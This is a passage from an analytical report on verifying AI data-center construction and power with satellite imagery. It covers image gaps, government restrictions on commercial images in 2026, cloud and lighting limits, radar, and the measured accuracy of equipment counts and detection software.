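| 4 | 45 MW | March 5, 2026 | May 12, 2026 | 68 days |
| 5 | 83 MW | May 12, 2026 | August 18, 2026 | 98 days |

The starting date for almost half of the campus's 170 MW is therefore uncertain by up to three months. After Building 1 began operating, the timeline has no observations between June 11, 2025 and March 5, 2026, and workers added cooling towers to Building 4 during those almost nine months. An analyst counting that building's towers in January 2026 would have relied on an image from the previous June.

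Epoch AI fills some gaps from other sources. It uses an official ceremony to help date the clearing. For Building 2, it uses a local government notice of a completion filing around September 23, 2026, then allows three months for server installation. This is reasonable, but the expected December start depends on the notice and the assumed installation time, and there is no sharp image after August 20 to check either.

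More frequent images would have been affordable for a single site. One image a month from October 2023 to August 2026 would total 35 images and cost about $10,000 to $100,000, at $300 to $3,000 each. But Epoch AI's database covers many campuses, and the same schedule for 50 of them would cost about $500,000 to $5 million.

### What US law allows

Since 1992, US companies have needed a license from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration to operate imaging satellites. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026), each license lets the government order a company to withhold images for national security reasons, a power known as shutter control. A 2020 rule change narrowed this power, partly because foreign satellites can take many of the same pictures. Any restriction must now cover the smallest area for the shortest time necessary.

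The US government has never formally used shutter control, but it has restricted images in other ways. In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the Pentagon bought all the available imaging time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country at high resolution. More recently, companies have imposed their own restrictions. Planet and Maxar limited or delayed images of Gaza after October 2023, and in May 2024 Ukraine announced an agreement with unnamed satellite companies to limit images of its territory.

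Voluntary restrictions are harder for an outsider to challenge because the 2020 limits on area and duration apply only to government orders, not to requests that a company agrees to. Companies also have a commercial reason to agree, because the US government is a major customer.

### Images withheld in 2026

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026 led to the widest restrictions so far. Columbia Journalism Review has the fullest account of the spring restrictions. CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* gives an earlier date for one of Planet's notices, and Shakil's *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (2026) describes Vantor's limits. Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran* (2026) covers the release of Planet's images in July. Al Arabiya's *EU grants us request to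 delay satellite images’ release* (2026) and an AFP report on Noovo Info, *L’UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient* (2026), cover the free European images. Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026) summarizes a New York Times opinion video about the situation in November.

| Date in 2026 | Provider | Area | Restriction | Source |
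|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 6 | Planet | Gulf states, Iraq and adjacent conflict zones | Four-day delay on new images | Columbia Journalism Review |
| March 9 or 11 | Planet | The same, plus all of Iran and nearby allied bases | Delay extended to 14 days | CBS News; Columbia Journalism Review |
| From March | Vantor | Parts of the Middle East | Limits on who can order new images or buy existing ones | Shakil |
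| From March | Copernicus | Gaza City, the Israeli coast and part of the West Bank | Delays of more than 24 hours | Noovo Info |
| April 4 | Planet | Iran and the surrounding conflict region | Indefinite hold on images from March 9 onward, with case-by-case exceptions | Shakil |
| By July 5 | Planet | The same | About 250,000 images restored | Israel National News |
| July 13 | Copernicus | The Gulf | 24-hour delay on Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 images, at US request | Al Arabiya |
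| November | Planet | Wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon | Access restricted at US request | Abdel-Ghani |

In March, Planet and Vantor both said that no government had ordered them to restrict images, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. In April, Planet told customers that the US government had asked all providers to withhold images indefinitely. Vantor said that nobody in the government had contacted it and that it was following its own long-standing policy.

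It is unclear when the restrictions reported in November began. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in July that Planet had restored its Middle East images, but US attacks on Iran resumed that month. On October 6, the reseller Apollo Mapping told customers in *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* that the zones where it could not deliver high-resolution images had shrunk. By the end of November, Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) again described limits by Planet, including in Gaza and southern Lebanon. Either Planet imposed a new restriction in the fall or parts of an older one remained.

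The European record is also confusing. The EU annulled its July decision two weeks after publishing it, but the investigative outlet Bellingcat found in late October that delays persisted over the eastern Mediterranean, the Red Sea, the Gulf of Aden and the Gulf of Oman. Noovo Info reports that the European Commission acknowledged "restrictive measures" on November 5 without saying where they applied.

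More formal controls may follow. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the whole commercial imaging industry, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026).

### Working without government access

Most AI campuses are far from the Gulf, but some important ones are near it. The Gulf states named in Planet's March notices include the United Arab Emirates, where Khazna is building its Ajman data center. A 14-day delay would hardly have affected anyone following that project, but under an indefinite hold, an analyst trying to check a company's claim in May could not have known that the images would return in July.

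The kind of restriction also determines which images an analyst can get later. Planet's satellites kept taking pictures during the hold, so the archive was largely intact when the company reopened it. Vantor's satellites photograph what customers order. If its limits stopped the only customer who wanted an image of a certain campus from ordering one, the image was never taken, and lifting the limits later cannot provide a record of, for example, an equipment yard before it was filled.

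Apollo Mapping's notice mentions security zones in parts of Europe and North America as well as in the Middle East. It does not give their locations, so there is no evidence that they covered any data centers. But they show that images of a campus can become harder to buy even when it is thousands of kilometers from the fighting.

Some journalists who lost access to Planet in the spring bought images from Airbus, which charges in the low hundreds of dollars per image, or from resellers in Germany, South Korea and Australia. Using a supplier outside the United States is an obvious way to guard against a US restriction, although Airbus would not discuss its own policy for the region with Columbia Journalism Review. Chinese images carry a legal risk for some buyers. In May the United States sanctioned three Chinese companies for supplying images to Iran.

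Free 10 m images can help verify sharper ones. Kelevitch (2026) recounts in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* that the Washington Post collected 128 sharp satellite images of damaged US bases, published by Iranian state-affiliated media, and checked 109 of them against Sentinel-2. Sentinel-2 could not have revealed most of the details, but it could show whether a building that looked destroyed in the Iranian image had changed on the ground. An analyst could use the same method to check construction photographs from a developer, who has an interest in what they show. A coarse independent image can confirm that a roof or a long equipment yard existed by the date claimed, but not the number of chillers.

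Governments can also reserve capacity, as Germany has, or operate their own satellites. Turkey's Göktürk-1 has a GSD of 70 cm and passes over Turkish territory about every two days, according to Kelevitch. A private analyst has to assume that access may stop without warning, and the cheapest precaution is to buy a sharp baseline image of each important campus while such images are still for sale. If access then stops, the analyst still has a reliable count from a known date to compare with whatever coarse images remain available.

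## How much do cloud, haze and darkness take away?

Software that scans daily satellite images finds cloud over a typical patch of land about half the time. Ordinary cameras cannot see through cloud, so many passes over a campus produce no usable image of it. The loss is small in the deserts of the Gulf and severe in the wet tropics. In the far north, winter darkness stops ordinary photography altogether.

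### Cloud cover over land

MODIS instruments on two NASA satellites, Terra and Aqua, have observed the world's clouds since the early 2000s. From 12 years of Terra data and nine of Aqua data, King and colleagues (2013) calculated an average cloud cover of about 67% for the whole globe and 55% for land. Cloud cover over land has a distinct seasonal cycle and is somewhat higher in the afternoon. Most high-resolution imaging satellites pass over in mid-morning, when land is slightly less cloudy.

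Average cloud cover differs from the chance of a blocked view. According to NASA's *Monthly Cloud Fraction (Terra/MODIS)*, scientists count the cloudy pixels in a block of 25 one-square-kilometer pixels and divide by 25. A block with 10 cloudy pixels has a cloud fraction of 40%, but a campus inside it may be entirely clear or entirely hidden. Completely clear skies are also rarer than the average suggests. The South African news site IT-Online puts them at 30% of skies over land, compared with the 45% left after subtracting the average cover from 100%.

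For a single campus, the share of days with cloud overhead is more useful. *Remotely Sensed High-Resolution Global Cloud Dynamics for Predicting Ecosystem and Biodiversity Distributions* (Wilson and Jetz, 2016) maps this for nearly all land at about 1 km resolution, using 15 years of twice-daily MODIS images. It defines cloud frequency as the proportion of days on which the software flagged cloud in a pixel. The median is 51%, but the figure is 80% or more in equatorial South America, the Congo basin and Southeast Asia.

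Measured cloud cover depends on the software used to detect clouds. Wilson, Parmentier and Jetz (2014), in *Systematic land cover bias in Collection 5 MODIS cloud mask*, found that an older version of one NASA cloud mask labeled too many observations as cloudy. A difference of a few percentage points between two cloud datasets therefore means little.

### Seven data-center regions

Wilson and Jetz's map is the best basis for comparing campuses because it uses one definition of "cloudy" everywhere. It places Johor, in southern Malaysia, in a region where at least 80% of days are cloudy. Weather summaries for individual cities use other definitions, so the table supports only a rough ranking. The Abilene figures come from *Abilene, Texas climate*, whose cloud data are modeled estimates from NASA, and the Memphis figures come from WeatherSpark's *June Weather in Memphis Tennessee, United States*.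 The rain figures for Guiyang, the capital of Guizhou, and for Narvik (*Narvik weather by month*) come from the travel site Weather2Travel. The entries for Inner Mongolia and the Emirates describe the general climate.

| Region | Cloud | Days with rain |
|---|---|---|
| Ajman, Emirates | Desert, mostly clear | Few |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Dry, cloudiest in summer | Mostly in summer |
| Abilene, Texas | Average cover 38% in July, 54% in February and March | 19% over the year |
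| Memphis, Tennessee | More than 60% of the sky covered 30% of the time in mid-August, 51% in early January | 22% to 39%, by date |
| Guizhou, southern China | Often overcast | 52% over the year |
| Johor, Malaysia | Cloudy on at least 80% of days (regional figure) | Frequent all year |
| Narvik, Norway | No sunshine in January | 20 days in January |

Abilene probably has clearer skies than Memphis. Clouds cover less than 70% of Abilene's sky on about 65% of January days and 81% of July days. They cover less than 60% of Memphis's sky about 49% of the time in early January and 70% in mid-August. The Memphis figures use a stricter cutoff, which explains part of the difference, but Memphis also has more rainy days.

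Guiyang has some rain on 13 to 19 days of every month. In January, 14 rainy days bring only 0.7 inches in total, which suggests long spells of drizzle under low cloud. Rainy days are an imperfect measure of cloud cover, though, because an overcast day can stay dry and afternoon rain can follow a clear morning.

City and regional figures are least reliable in mountains, where Wilson and Jetz often found stark changes in cloud cover over very short distances. This particularly affects the figures for Guizhou and Narvik. The cloud data behind the Memphis figures come from a weather model with a 50 km grid, which is too coarse to show such changes.

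### The chance of at least one clear image

Suppose each attempt to photograph a site has the same chance *p* of a clear view, and that one attempt tells us nothing about the next. The chance that all of *n* attempts fail is then (1 − p)^n, so:

chance of at least one clear image = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a cable trench stays open for three weeks, with an imaging attempt every three days, or seven in all. If each attempt has a chance *p* of 0.4 of producing a clear image, the chance that all seven fail is 0.6^7, or about 3%, so the chance of at least one clear image is about 97%. If *p* is 0.15, the chance that all seven fail is 0.85^7, or about 32%, and the chance of at least one clear image drops to about 68%.

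These values of *p* roughly match real places. Abilene has about 139 days a year (38%) with no more than 30% cloud. In regions such as Johor, where at least 80% of days are cloudy, *p* is 0.2 or less.

| Clear attempts needed: one or more out of | *p* = 0.4 | *p* = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 15% |
| 2 | 64% | 28% |
| 4 | 87% | 48% |
| 7 | 97% | 68% |
| 15 | Over 99% | 91% |

Seven attempts in three weeks is generous. At 40° north, a single satellite like WorldView-3 can view a site from within 20° of vertical only four or five times in that period. If its operator accepts the order on one pass in three, the analyst gets one or two attempts and, at a *p* of 0.15, will probably not see the trench.

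The chance of success also depends on the season. At Abilene, seven attempts have a 91% chance of success in March, which has nine clear days, and a 99% chance in October, which has 15.

### Why cloudy spells make the figures too optimistic

Weather comes in spells, so a cloudy attempt makes another cloudy attempt more likely. If *q* is the chance of a clear view right after a cloudy attempt, the formula becomes:

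chance of at least one clear image = 1 − (1 − p) × (1 − q)^(n − 1)

If *q* is half of *p*, the chance of seeing the trench falls from 97% to 84% when *p* is 0.4, and from 68% to 47% when *p* is 0.15. Halving is a pessimistic assumption for attempts three days apart, because many weather systems pass in less time. It is more plausible for attempts on neighboring days, which are common for satellites, so a second attempt the next day may add little.

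Differences between years have a similar effect. Wilson and Jetz found that the cloud frequency of a given month typically has a year-to-year standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. If *p* averages 0.15 but is 0.26 in good years and 0.04 in bad ones, the trench has an 88% chance of appearing in a clear image in a good year and a 25% chance in a bad one. The average is 56%, compared with 68% from the simple formula.

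Waiting for a clearer season works in some places. In India's monsoon regions, monthly cloud frequency varies by about 30 percentage points over the year, so an analyst who wants to count chillers can wait for the dry months. In the wet tropical forests, it varies by only about 6 points around an average of 80%, so much of the wet tropics has no clear season to wait for. Waiting also does not help an analyst who wants to see an open trench, because the trench would be filled in before a clear season arrived.

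In *Sentinel-2 cloudless 2019* (2020), EOX, which makes cloud-free maps, took the median, or middle value, of a full year of images from the Suomi-NPP weather satellite. A place looks white in the result if bright cloud covered it on more than half the days. The northern Andes, the west coast of central Africa and Indonesia were white, and EOX wrote that cloud in some regions seemed permanent at the time of day when the satellite passed.

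That overstates the problem for an analyst who can wait, because a place that looks white in the median could still have 100 clear days a year. Johor lies close to Indonesia's islands, yet the Federation of American Scientists' guide includes a sharp image of cooling towers at Iskandar Puteri, in Johor, from April 29, 2025. The Federation still considers cloud a significant barrier in very cloudy or rainy regions, even though satellites pass often enough. An analyst can reasonably hope for one good image there of equipment that stays in place for years, but not for a regular series.

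An analyst can also measure the gaps at a campus instead of assuming a value for *p*. *Global overview of cloud-, snow-, and shade-free Landsat (1982-2024) and Sentinel-2 (2015-2024)*, a public dataset, records the days with usable observations at points 0.18° apart, or about 20 km from north to south. The point nearest a campus shows the longest gap in each year. Because the dataset also rejects snow and shade, it overstates winter gaps for someone counting large equipment.

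### Cloud in the scene and cloud over the yard

Suppliers usually advertise cloud cover as a percentage of the whole scene, and they commonly promise no more than 15% for a new image. An equipment yard covers such a small part of the scene that this percentage can be badly misleading about whether the yard is visible.

Suppose 19 round clouds, each 1 km across, are scattered at random over a scene of 100 square kilometers and cover 15% of it. A row of chillers 107 m long has about an 84% chance of being completely clear. A campus 1.4 km on each side has only about a 34% chance, because a cloud is more likely to cover some part of a larger site. If the same amount of cloud forms a solid bank along one edge of the scene, the campus has about an 80% chance of being completely clear.

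Cloud shadows add to the loss, but the advertised cloud-cover percentage often excludes them. A cloud 1 km above the ground casts its shadow 1 km to one side when the sun is 45° above the horizon, and farther when the sun is lower.

A scene's cloud percentage can also make a useful image look worthless. In a scene with 70% scattered cloud, any one spot has about a 30% chance of falling in a gap, so 20 such scenes should show a given chiller about six times. An analyst who filters the archive for scenes with less than 15% cloud would miss those views. It is better to check the campus in every scene's preview. For a new order, the analyst should ask whether the supplier will apply the cloud limit to the campus or only to the whole scene.

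### Haze, dust and smoke

The small particles in haze block part of the light from the ground and scatter sunlight into the camera, which makes the whole image paler and lowers its contrast. Large objects remain easier to see than small ones, because blur has already removed much of the contrast between small objects.

In the earlier example of fans 1.2 m apart, blur cut the contrast to about six times the noise at 30 cm and twice the noise at 50 cm. Haze that halves this contrast brings it down to about three times the noise at 30 cm, where a careful count might still succeed. At 50 cm, the contrast is no greater than the noise. Raising the contrast on a screen doesn't help, because it amplifies the noise equally. The boxes themselves should still be visible in both images.

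Haze can make a scene with 0% cloud useless for counting fans, and cloud filters don't reliably remove hazy scenes. Thin high cloud causes the same problem.

Dust probably matters more than cloud in the Emirates. It weakens contrast while airborne, then settles on white roofs and chillers, making them closer in color to the sandy ground. Smoke can hide equipment as completely as cloud does, but a plume often covers only part of a campus, and an image from a few days later may be clear.

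### Snow and steam

Fresh snow makes roofs, rooftop units and bare ground almost the same color. It can also cover the strip of disturbed soil above a new cable. Shadows become the main clue, since a snow-covered chiller 3 m high still casts one. Snow disrupts monitoring with coarse images more, because one snowfall changes nearly every pixel and the software can't distinguish those changes from new equipment.

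Snow also makes cloud harder to detect. Wilson and Jetz note that brightness-based methods are less reliable over snow and cities, which can be as bright as cloud. At a snowy site such as Narvik or Horinger in winter, an automatic filter may reject a clear image, so the rejected images are worth checking by eye.

Snow can help show which chillers are running, because heat from a working chiller melts it, as Epoch AI's analysts saw at Zhangbei. An image from the day after a snowfall may therefore show this more clearly than one from a dry day.

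Steam from cooling towers creates a similar trade-off, because it shows that the towers are running but can hide their fans. Plumes are largest in cold, damp air. They also drift downwind and may hide a row of chillers next to the towers. An analyst can count the fans in an image from a warm, dry day and use a cold-day image only to judge whether the towers are running.

### Low sun and polar night

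Night is rarely a problem, because chillers stay in place and can be imaged the next morning. Low winter sun is a bigger problem. At 40° north, the mid-morning sun is about 66° high in late June and 23° high in late December. Flat ground therefore receives about 43% as much direct sunlight in December as in June, and the light's longer path through the atmosphere reduces that further. If most of the noise comes from the random arrival of light, the signal-to-noise ratio falls to about two-thirds of its June value. Fans that are just countable in June may not be countable in December, even outside the long shadows of the halls.

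Narvik, at 68°26′ north, is an extreme case. Its polar night, when the sun does not rise, lasts from December 6 to January 6, according to Climates to Travel. The period without usable photographs is much longer, because the noon sun stays below 15°, the lowest sun elevation at which Maxar accepts orders, for almost five months, from about October 10 to March 4. The mountains around the city's deep fjord can block a low sun for even longer.

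A satellite passing in that period may still take a picture, particularly near the beginning or end, but shadows could cover most of the campus. Daylight is ample in summer because the sun does not set from May 25 to July 20. An analyst following a site near Narvik should try to get sharp images in early October and again in March, though cloud may spoil either one, since operators can install a great deal of equipment in the five months between them.

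### How image gaps become date uncertainty

As with construction stages, an analyst can only tell that equipment arrived between the last clear image without it and the first clear image that shows it. If the two images are *G* days apart and the analyst picks the midpoint, the estimate can be wrong by up to *G* ÷ 2 days. If every day in the gap is equally likely, the average error is *G* ÷ 4 days.

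Cloud lengthens this gap. With an attempt every three days, clear images are on average 3 ÷ *p* days apart, or 7.5 days when *p* is 0.4 and 20 days when it is 0.15. But equipment is more likely to arrive during a long gap than a short one, simply because long gaps take up more of the calendar. Assuming independent attempts, the average length of the gap that contains the arrival is:

average gap containing the arrival = days between attempts × (2 − p) ÷ p

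This comes to 12 days when *p* is 0.4 and 37 days when it is 0.15. Quoting the average spacing between clear images therefore makes the date look almost twice as certain as it is. Cloudy spells widen the gap further.

In practice, missing images often matter more than cloud. At Horinger, Epoch AI's image of February 24, 2025 showed that Building 4 still lacked several cooling towers. The towers were in place 374 days later, on March 5, 2026. The midpoint, August 30, 2025, could be off by about six months either way as an estimate of when they were installed. Epoch AI's entry for June 8, 2025 mentions paving around Building 4 but not its towers. If the towers were still missing then, the gap shrinks to 270 days and the midpoint moves to October 21.

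Epoch AI does not attribute this gap to cloud, and cloud is an unlikely explanation. Sentinel-2 would have passed about 75 times in 374 days, and about 30 of those passes would have been clear if *p* was 0.4. At Sentinel-2's 10 m resolution, a group of large towers might change a few pixels, enough to suggest when they arrived but not to count them. Planet's 3 m images would be better because Planet takes them almost daily and each tower would span about two pixels.

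Satellite images can sometimes answer a question despite a long gap between them. The sharp images of Ajman that the Federation of American Scientists used have a 55-day gap around Khazna's April 2025 claim about its steel. The foundations were still unfinished at the end of that gap, so the frame could not have been complete by April.

### What radar adds to the dates

Synthetic-aperture radar (SAR) works through cloud and darkness, so nearly every attempt produces an image. With a radar image every three days, the last image before an arrival and the first one after it would be three days apart, instead of the average 12 or 37 days for photographs. At Narvik, radar could also follow construction through the winter.

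At Horinger, eight evenly spaced radar images between June 8, 2025 and March 5, 2026 would have divided the 270 days into 30-day periods. At Umbra's price of $2,600 per scene at 50 cm resolution, they would have cost $20,800. New bright echoes beside Building 4 would have shown roughly when something large and metallic appeared there, unless the hall's layover or radar shadow covered the spot.

The clear photograph of March 2026 shows that the new objects were cooling towers, which the radar images would not establish on their own. To say that an earlier radar image also shows cooling towers, we have to assume that the same objects were already there. Builders might have stored crates on the spot first, or put up the towers' frames months before fitting the fans. Radar images taken at the same angle make this easier to check, because a change in the pattern of echoes would suggest that something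 else had replaced the first objects.

The cable trench is harder to observe. If cloud hides it for the whole three weeks, comparing the phase of radar images from before and after might still show where the workers dug, but not what they buried. Even the signs of digging may be undetectable in a place as wet as Johor.

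## How accurate are the identifications and counts that have been made?

Nobody appears to have published an error rate for counting chillers or generators at data centers in satellite images. The evidence comes from a small test of a data-center classifier, Epoch AI's checks of its own power estimates, and tests of software that finds cooling towers in sharper aerial images. An analyst can miss a whole site, misidentify its equipment or miscount it, and many of the published figures combine these errors.

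### Missed sites and the 10 MW finding

In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published a classifier that recognizes data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report in *How to Catch a GPU* that it found every data center above 10 MW in its sample. It missed all four below 10 MW (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). They base their statement that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 MW on this result.

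Four misses are weak evidence about small sites in general, because a classifier that finds half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real threshold could be anywhere in that range.

The perfect record above 10 MW is hard to interpret because Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many sites of that size the sample contained. If the true detection rate is *r*, the chance of finding all of *n* sites is *r*^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% gives the lowest detection rate reasonably consistent with a perfect record. That rate is 74% for 10 sites, 90% for 30 and 97% for 100. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10 MW figure depends on a single analysis, which they argue is enough to show that detection is possible at that size, but not that smaller sites are undetectable.

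They also give no false-alarm rate, which matters more when searching a whole country. They cite an estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who study computing power and AI policy, of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide. If a search covered a million large buildings, 1,000 of them data centers of this size, and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms, or ten for every real data center. Many of the real data centers would not be AI sites. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data-center power was used for work other than AI.

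Detection probably gets harder somewhere around 10 MW, because smaller data centers can use the same kinds of cooling equipment as ordinary buildings. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, cooling towers and large water-cooled chillers are economic only above 5 to 10 MW. A 10 MW AI facility could fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, where a cooling tower would be unusual, since only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have one. At 1 MW, a data center is more likely to use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels. At 0.1 MW, it fits in a 12 m container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

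Large sites do not always have cooling towers. The buildings at Stargate Abilene draw far more than 10 MW each and use air-cooled chillers, so an analyst has to count the chillers. Amazon's standard buildings are harder to classify because they have no obvious external cooling. Epoch AI says one of these buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips, which would probably draw more than 10 MW, so a classifier that relies on cooling equipment could miss a large site.

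Someone trying to avoid detection could also split up a large cluster. Scher and Thiergart describe 100,000 H100 chips divided among 20 data centers, each drawing about 6 MW. A method that found every site above 10 MW might miss all 20. Scher and Thiergart expect training across such sites to become practical, at a cost that a government could accept.

Epoch AI's database does not provide a miss rate for large sites. It covers an estimated 46% of AI computing capacity. Some of the gap is deliberate, because the database mostly excludes data centers that opened before 2024. The rest of the gap includes sites that Epoch AI knows about but has not yet analyzed, and any it has failed to find.

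### Epoch AI's checks on its power estimates

Epoch AI has compared its estimates with outside figures more openly than other groups that publish such work. Its cooling model uses this formula:

power for computing equipment = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies. Checking the result tests the identification, count, assumed capacity and overhead together. If an analyst misses 10% of the chillers but overestimates each one's capacity by 11%, the errors nearly cancel and the total looks accurate.

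The Colossus comparison in the table comes from the Federation of American Scientists, and the others come from Epoch AI.

| Check | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling capacity of a Google building in Omaha, against a permit | 210.5 MW estimated; about 211.7 MW from the permit | One building, seen in an aerial image |
| Power estimates against reference values | 77% to 118% of the reference | Epoch AI had tuned the model on these references |
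| Power at xAI's Colossus | About 200 to 500 MW estimated; 300 MW published | The range is wide |
| Power per building at Stargate Abilene, from six sources | 139 to 190 MW | Shows agreement, not the true value |
| Expected error of any one estimate | Within a factor of 1.4, 80% of the time | Epoch AI's own analysis |

The Omaha check is the most informative about a count. Epoch AI based its cooling estimate on a count of seven cooling towers. The permit gave a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, or 211.7 MW of cooling by standard conversions. Missing one tower would have lowered the estimate to about 180 MW, an obvious mismatch. However, the image came from Vexcel's aircraft, so the result does not show that an analyst would do as well with a satellite image.

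The 77% to 118% range is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Epoch AI's largest error was higher at first, and its staff then adjusted the model using the reference data. A model usually fits the data used to adjust it better than it fits new sites. Some of the reference values are also estimates, such as a power figure calculated from the number of chips. Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and it describes its estimates for those as near-perfect. However, manufacturers' specifications suggest that the real capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs the equipment.

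The factor of 1.4 better indicates the uncertainty at a new site. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates the power for computing equipment across the whole site at 237 MW as of September 2026. If the factor applies there, the true value has an 80% chance of being between about 169 and 332 MW. The range would be almost as wide even if the tower count were exact, so it does not represent a 40% error in counting towers.

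These figures also leave out sites where the method doesn't work. The cooling model doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings, so failures there cannot count as errors. Epoch AI expects Amazon's standard design to become less practical as operators pack more power into each building.

### The mistake at Fairwater

The clearest published example of a wrong identification comes from Epoch AI's 1.5-gigawatt estimate for Microsoft's Fairwater site, in which analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. A cooling tower removes much more heat per fan because it evaporates water, so the analysts overestimated the heat removed by every fan in the array.

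Comparing the total with the size of the building catches only errors as large as that one. If a misidentification raised an estimate from 200 to 260 MW, the result would look reasonable and fall within the expected factor of 1.4. The published mistakes are therefore probably the obvious ones, and it is hard to say how many smaller ones remain in the database.

The evidence is more encouraging for the substations at Colossus. The Federation of American Scientists identified three in satellite images, and the local utility had already marked two of them on its own Google Earth image. The Federation inferred that the third could supply about 150 MW because it was roughly the same size as one planned for 150 MW. The utility's announcement of an additional 150 MW for the site supports the identification, but this was not a blind test, because the announcement came out in May 2025 and the Federation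 was interpreting an image from October.

### Gas turbines at Colossus

Photographs from a flight in spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at the same site, compared with 15 in the permits. xAI then responded to public complaints by removing some, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent ones. The Federation of American Scientists counted 12 in its satellite image from October 19.

Neither comparison with the permit required an exact count. The spring count was 20 turbines over the limit of 15, and the October count was three under it. If the October image had shown 15 or 16 turbines, the conclusion could have changed with an error of just one, such as missing an exhaust stack hidden behind another machine.

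The October image is good evidence that fewer turbines stood at the site that day than in the spring. The Federation says it proves that xAI changed its behavior, but it does not show where the other turbines went, whether xAI later brought any back, or whether the remaining 12 were running. The spring photographs were also taken at an angle from an aircraft looking southwest, so the counts of 35 and 12 come from different kinds of image as well as different dates.

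A count of installed turbines gives little information about how much the operator uses them. A turbine may be running at full power, idling, waiting for a fuel connection or kept as a spare. Total capacity also depends on turbine size. Twelve 2.5 MW turbines could supply 30 MW, while twelve 16 MW turbines could supply 192 MW. Fuel records or emissions measurements would be more useful for estimating pollution than another count.

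Thermal images can help, but some published examples are hard to check. SatVu released an image of a bitcoin-mining center in Rockdale, Texas, but did not disclose which facility it shows, according to the Space.com article *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. An outsider would need to know the facility to compare its heat with the operator's power use.

### Tests on cooling towers

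The best measurements of detection accuracy come from public health. Cooling towers can spread the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease, a severe form of pneumonia, so investigators need to find every tower near an outbreak. *Automated cooling tower detection through deep learning for Legionnaires' disease outbreak investigations* (Wong, Segura and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of the program TowerScout on Google Maps images. TowerScout uses one model to find possible towers and a second to examine the uncertain ones.

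They trained the program on 2,051 images containing 7,292 labeled towers. They then compared its results with human labels on separate images, including ones from Boston and from Athens, Georgia, two cities that were not in the training data:

| City | Labeled towers | Found | Missed | False alarms | Program's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York and Philadelphia | 1,663 | 1,582 (95%) | 81 | 174 | 1,756 |
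| Boston | 631 | 578 (92%) | 53 | 137 | 715 |
| Athens | 61 | 53 (87%) | 8 | 9 | 62 |

The program found the smallest share of the towers in Athens, yet its total there was the most accurate. It was off by one because the eight towers it missed were nearly offset by nine false ones. A chiller count that agrees with a permit can also include errors that cancel out.

Most false alarms were understandable mistakes, such as identifying other air-conditioning units, water towers and patio umbrellas as cooling towers. Some of the towers the program missed were blurry, partly hidden or in shadow. It also found real towers that the human labelers had missed. The labels covered only towers visible from above, which excludes any under a roof or with fans on the side.

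Experts can also disagree widely about the same images. Wong and colleagues asked four epidemiologists to mark every cooling tower in the same 45 blocks of New York City. Their counts averaged about 311 and ranged from 269 to 375, so the highest was 39% above the lowest. The program counted 351. Counts of data-center equipment should vary less, because an equipment yard is much less cluttered than Midtown rooftops.

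TowerScout produced many more false alarms when the state of Utah used it for a broad search than in the New York and Philadelphia test, where 90% of detections were correct. Neemann (2023), in *Results Update*, describes running it on aerial images of towns and the areas around large buildings. TowerScout marked 6,324 possible towers with a confidence score above 0.5, and reviewers confirmed 1,561 tower locations, about 25% of that number.

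Part of this drop probably comes from the choice of images. Wong and colleagues built their New York and Philadelphia set from addresses with known cooling towers, while most places in Utah have none. Every roof without a tower is another chance for a false alarm, as in the example of a classifier scanning a million buildings. The Utah images also looked different from the training images. The Utah reviewers focused on high-scoring detections, but Neemann notes that some detections with scores as low as 0.01 were real towers, so the number of missed towers is unknown.

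These tests used sharper images than commercial satellites provide. At the zoom level used in Utah, each pixel in the map tiles covers about 11 cm, although the original photographs may have been coarser. Esri, a mapping-software company, offers a similar cooling-tower detector. Its guide, *Introduction to the model*, calls for images with a resolution of 4 to 15 cm. The detector's average precision, which reflects how well it finds towers and avoids false alarms, is 0.72 out of 1.

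Large data-center cooling towers might be about as easy to detect from a satellite as small city cooling towers are from an aircraft. A 2.5 m rooftop fan spans 17 pixels in a 15 cm aerial image, and a 5.5 m fan at Omaha spans 18 pixels in a 30 cm satellite image. A chiller fan would span only about four pixels, so TowerScout's results don't justify confidence in counts of chiller fans.

Public health teams use the program to assist human reviewers. CDC's *AI's Role in Stopping Legionnaires' Disease* says the program cuts the time to identify towers from four hours to five minutes. The same approach would suit a data-center search. Software would propose candidates and analysts would check them, but someone would also need to check a sample of the images where the software found nothing.

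### General-purpose vision models

Newer models can search for an object from a description in words, without special training on that object. This would help with chillers, because few labeled images of them exist. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) tested several such models on aerial images and found that they made very different kinds of error.

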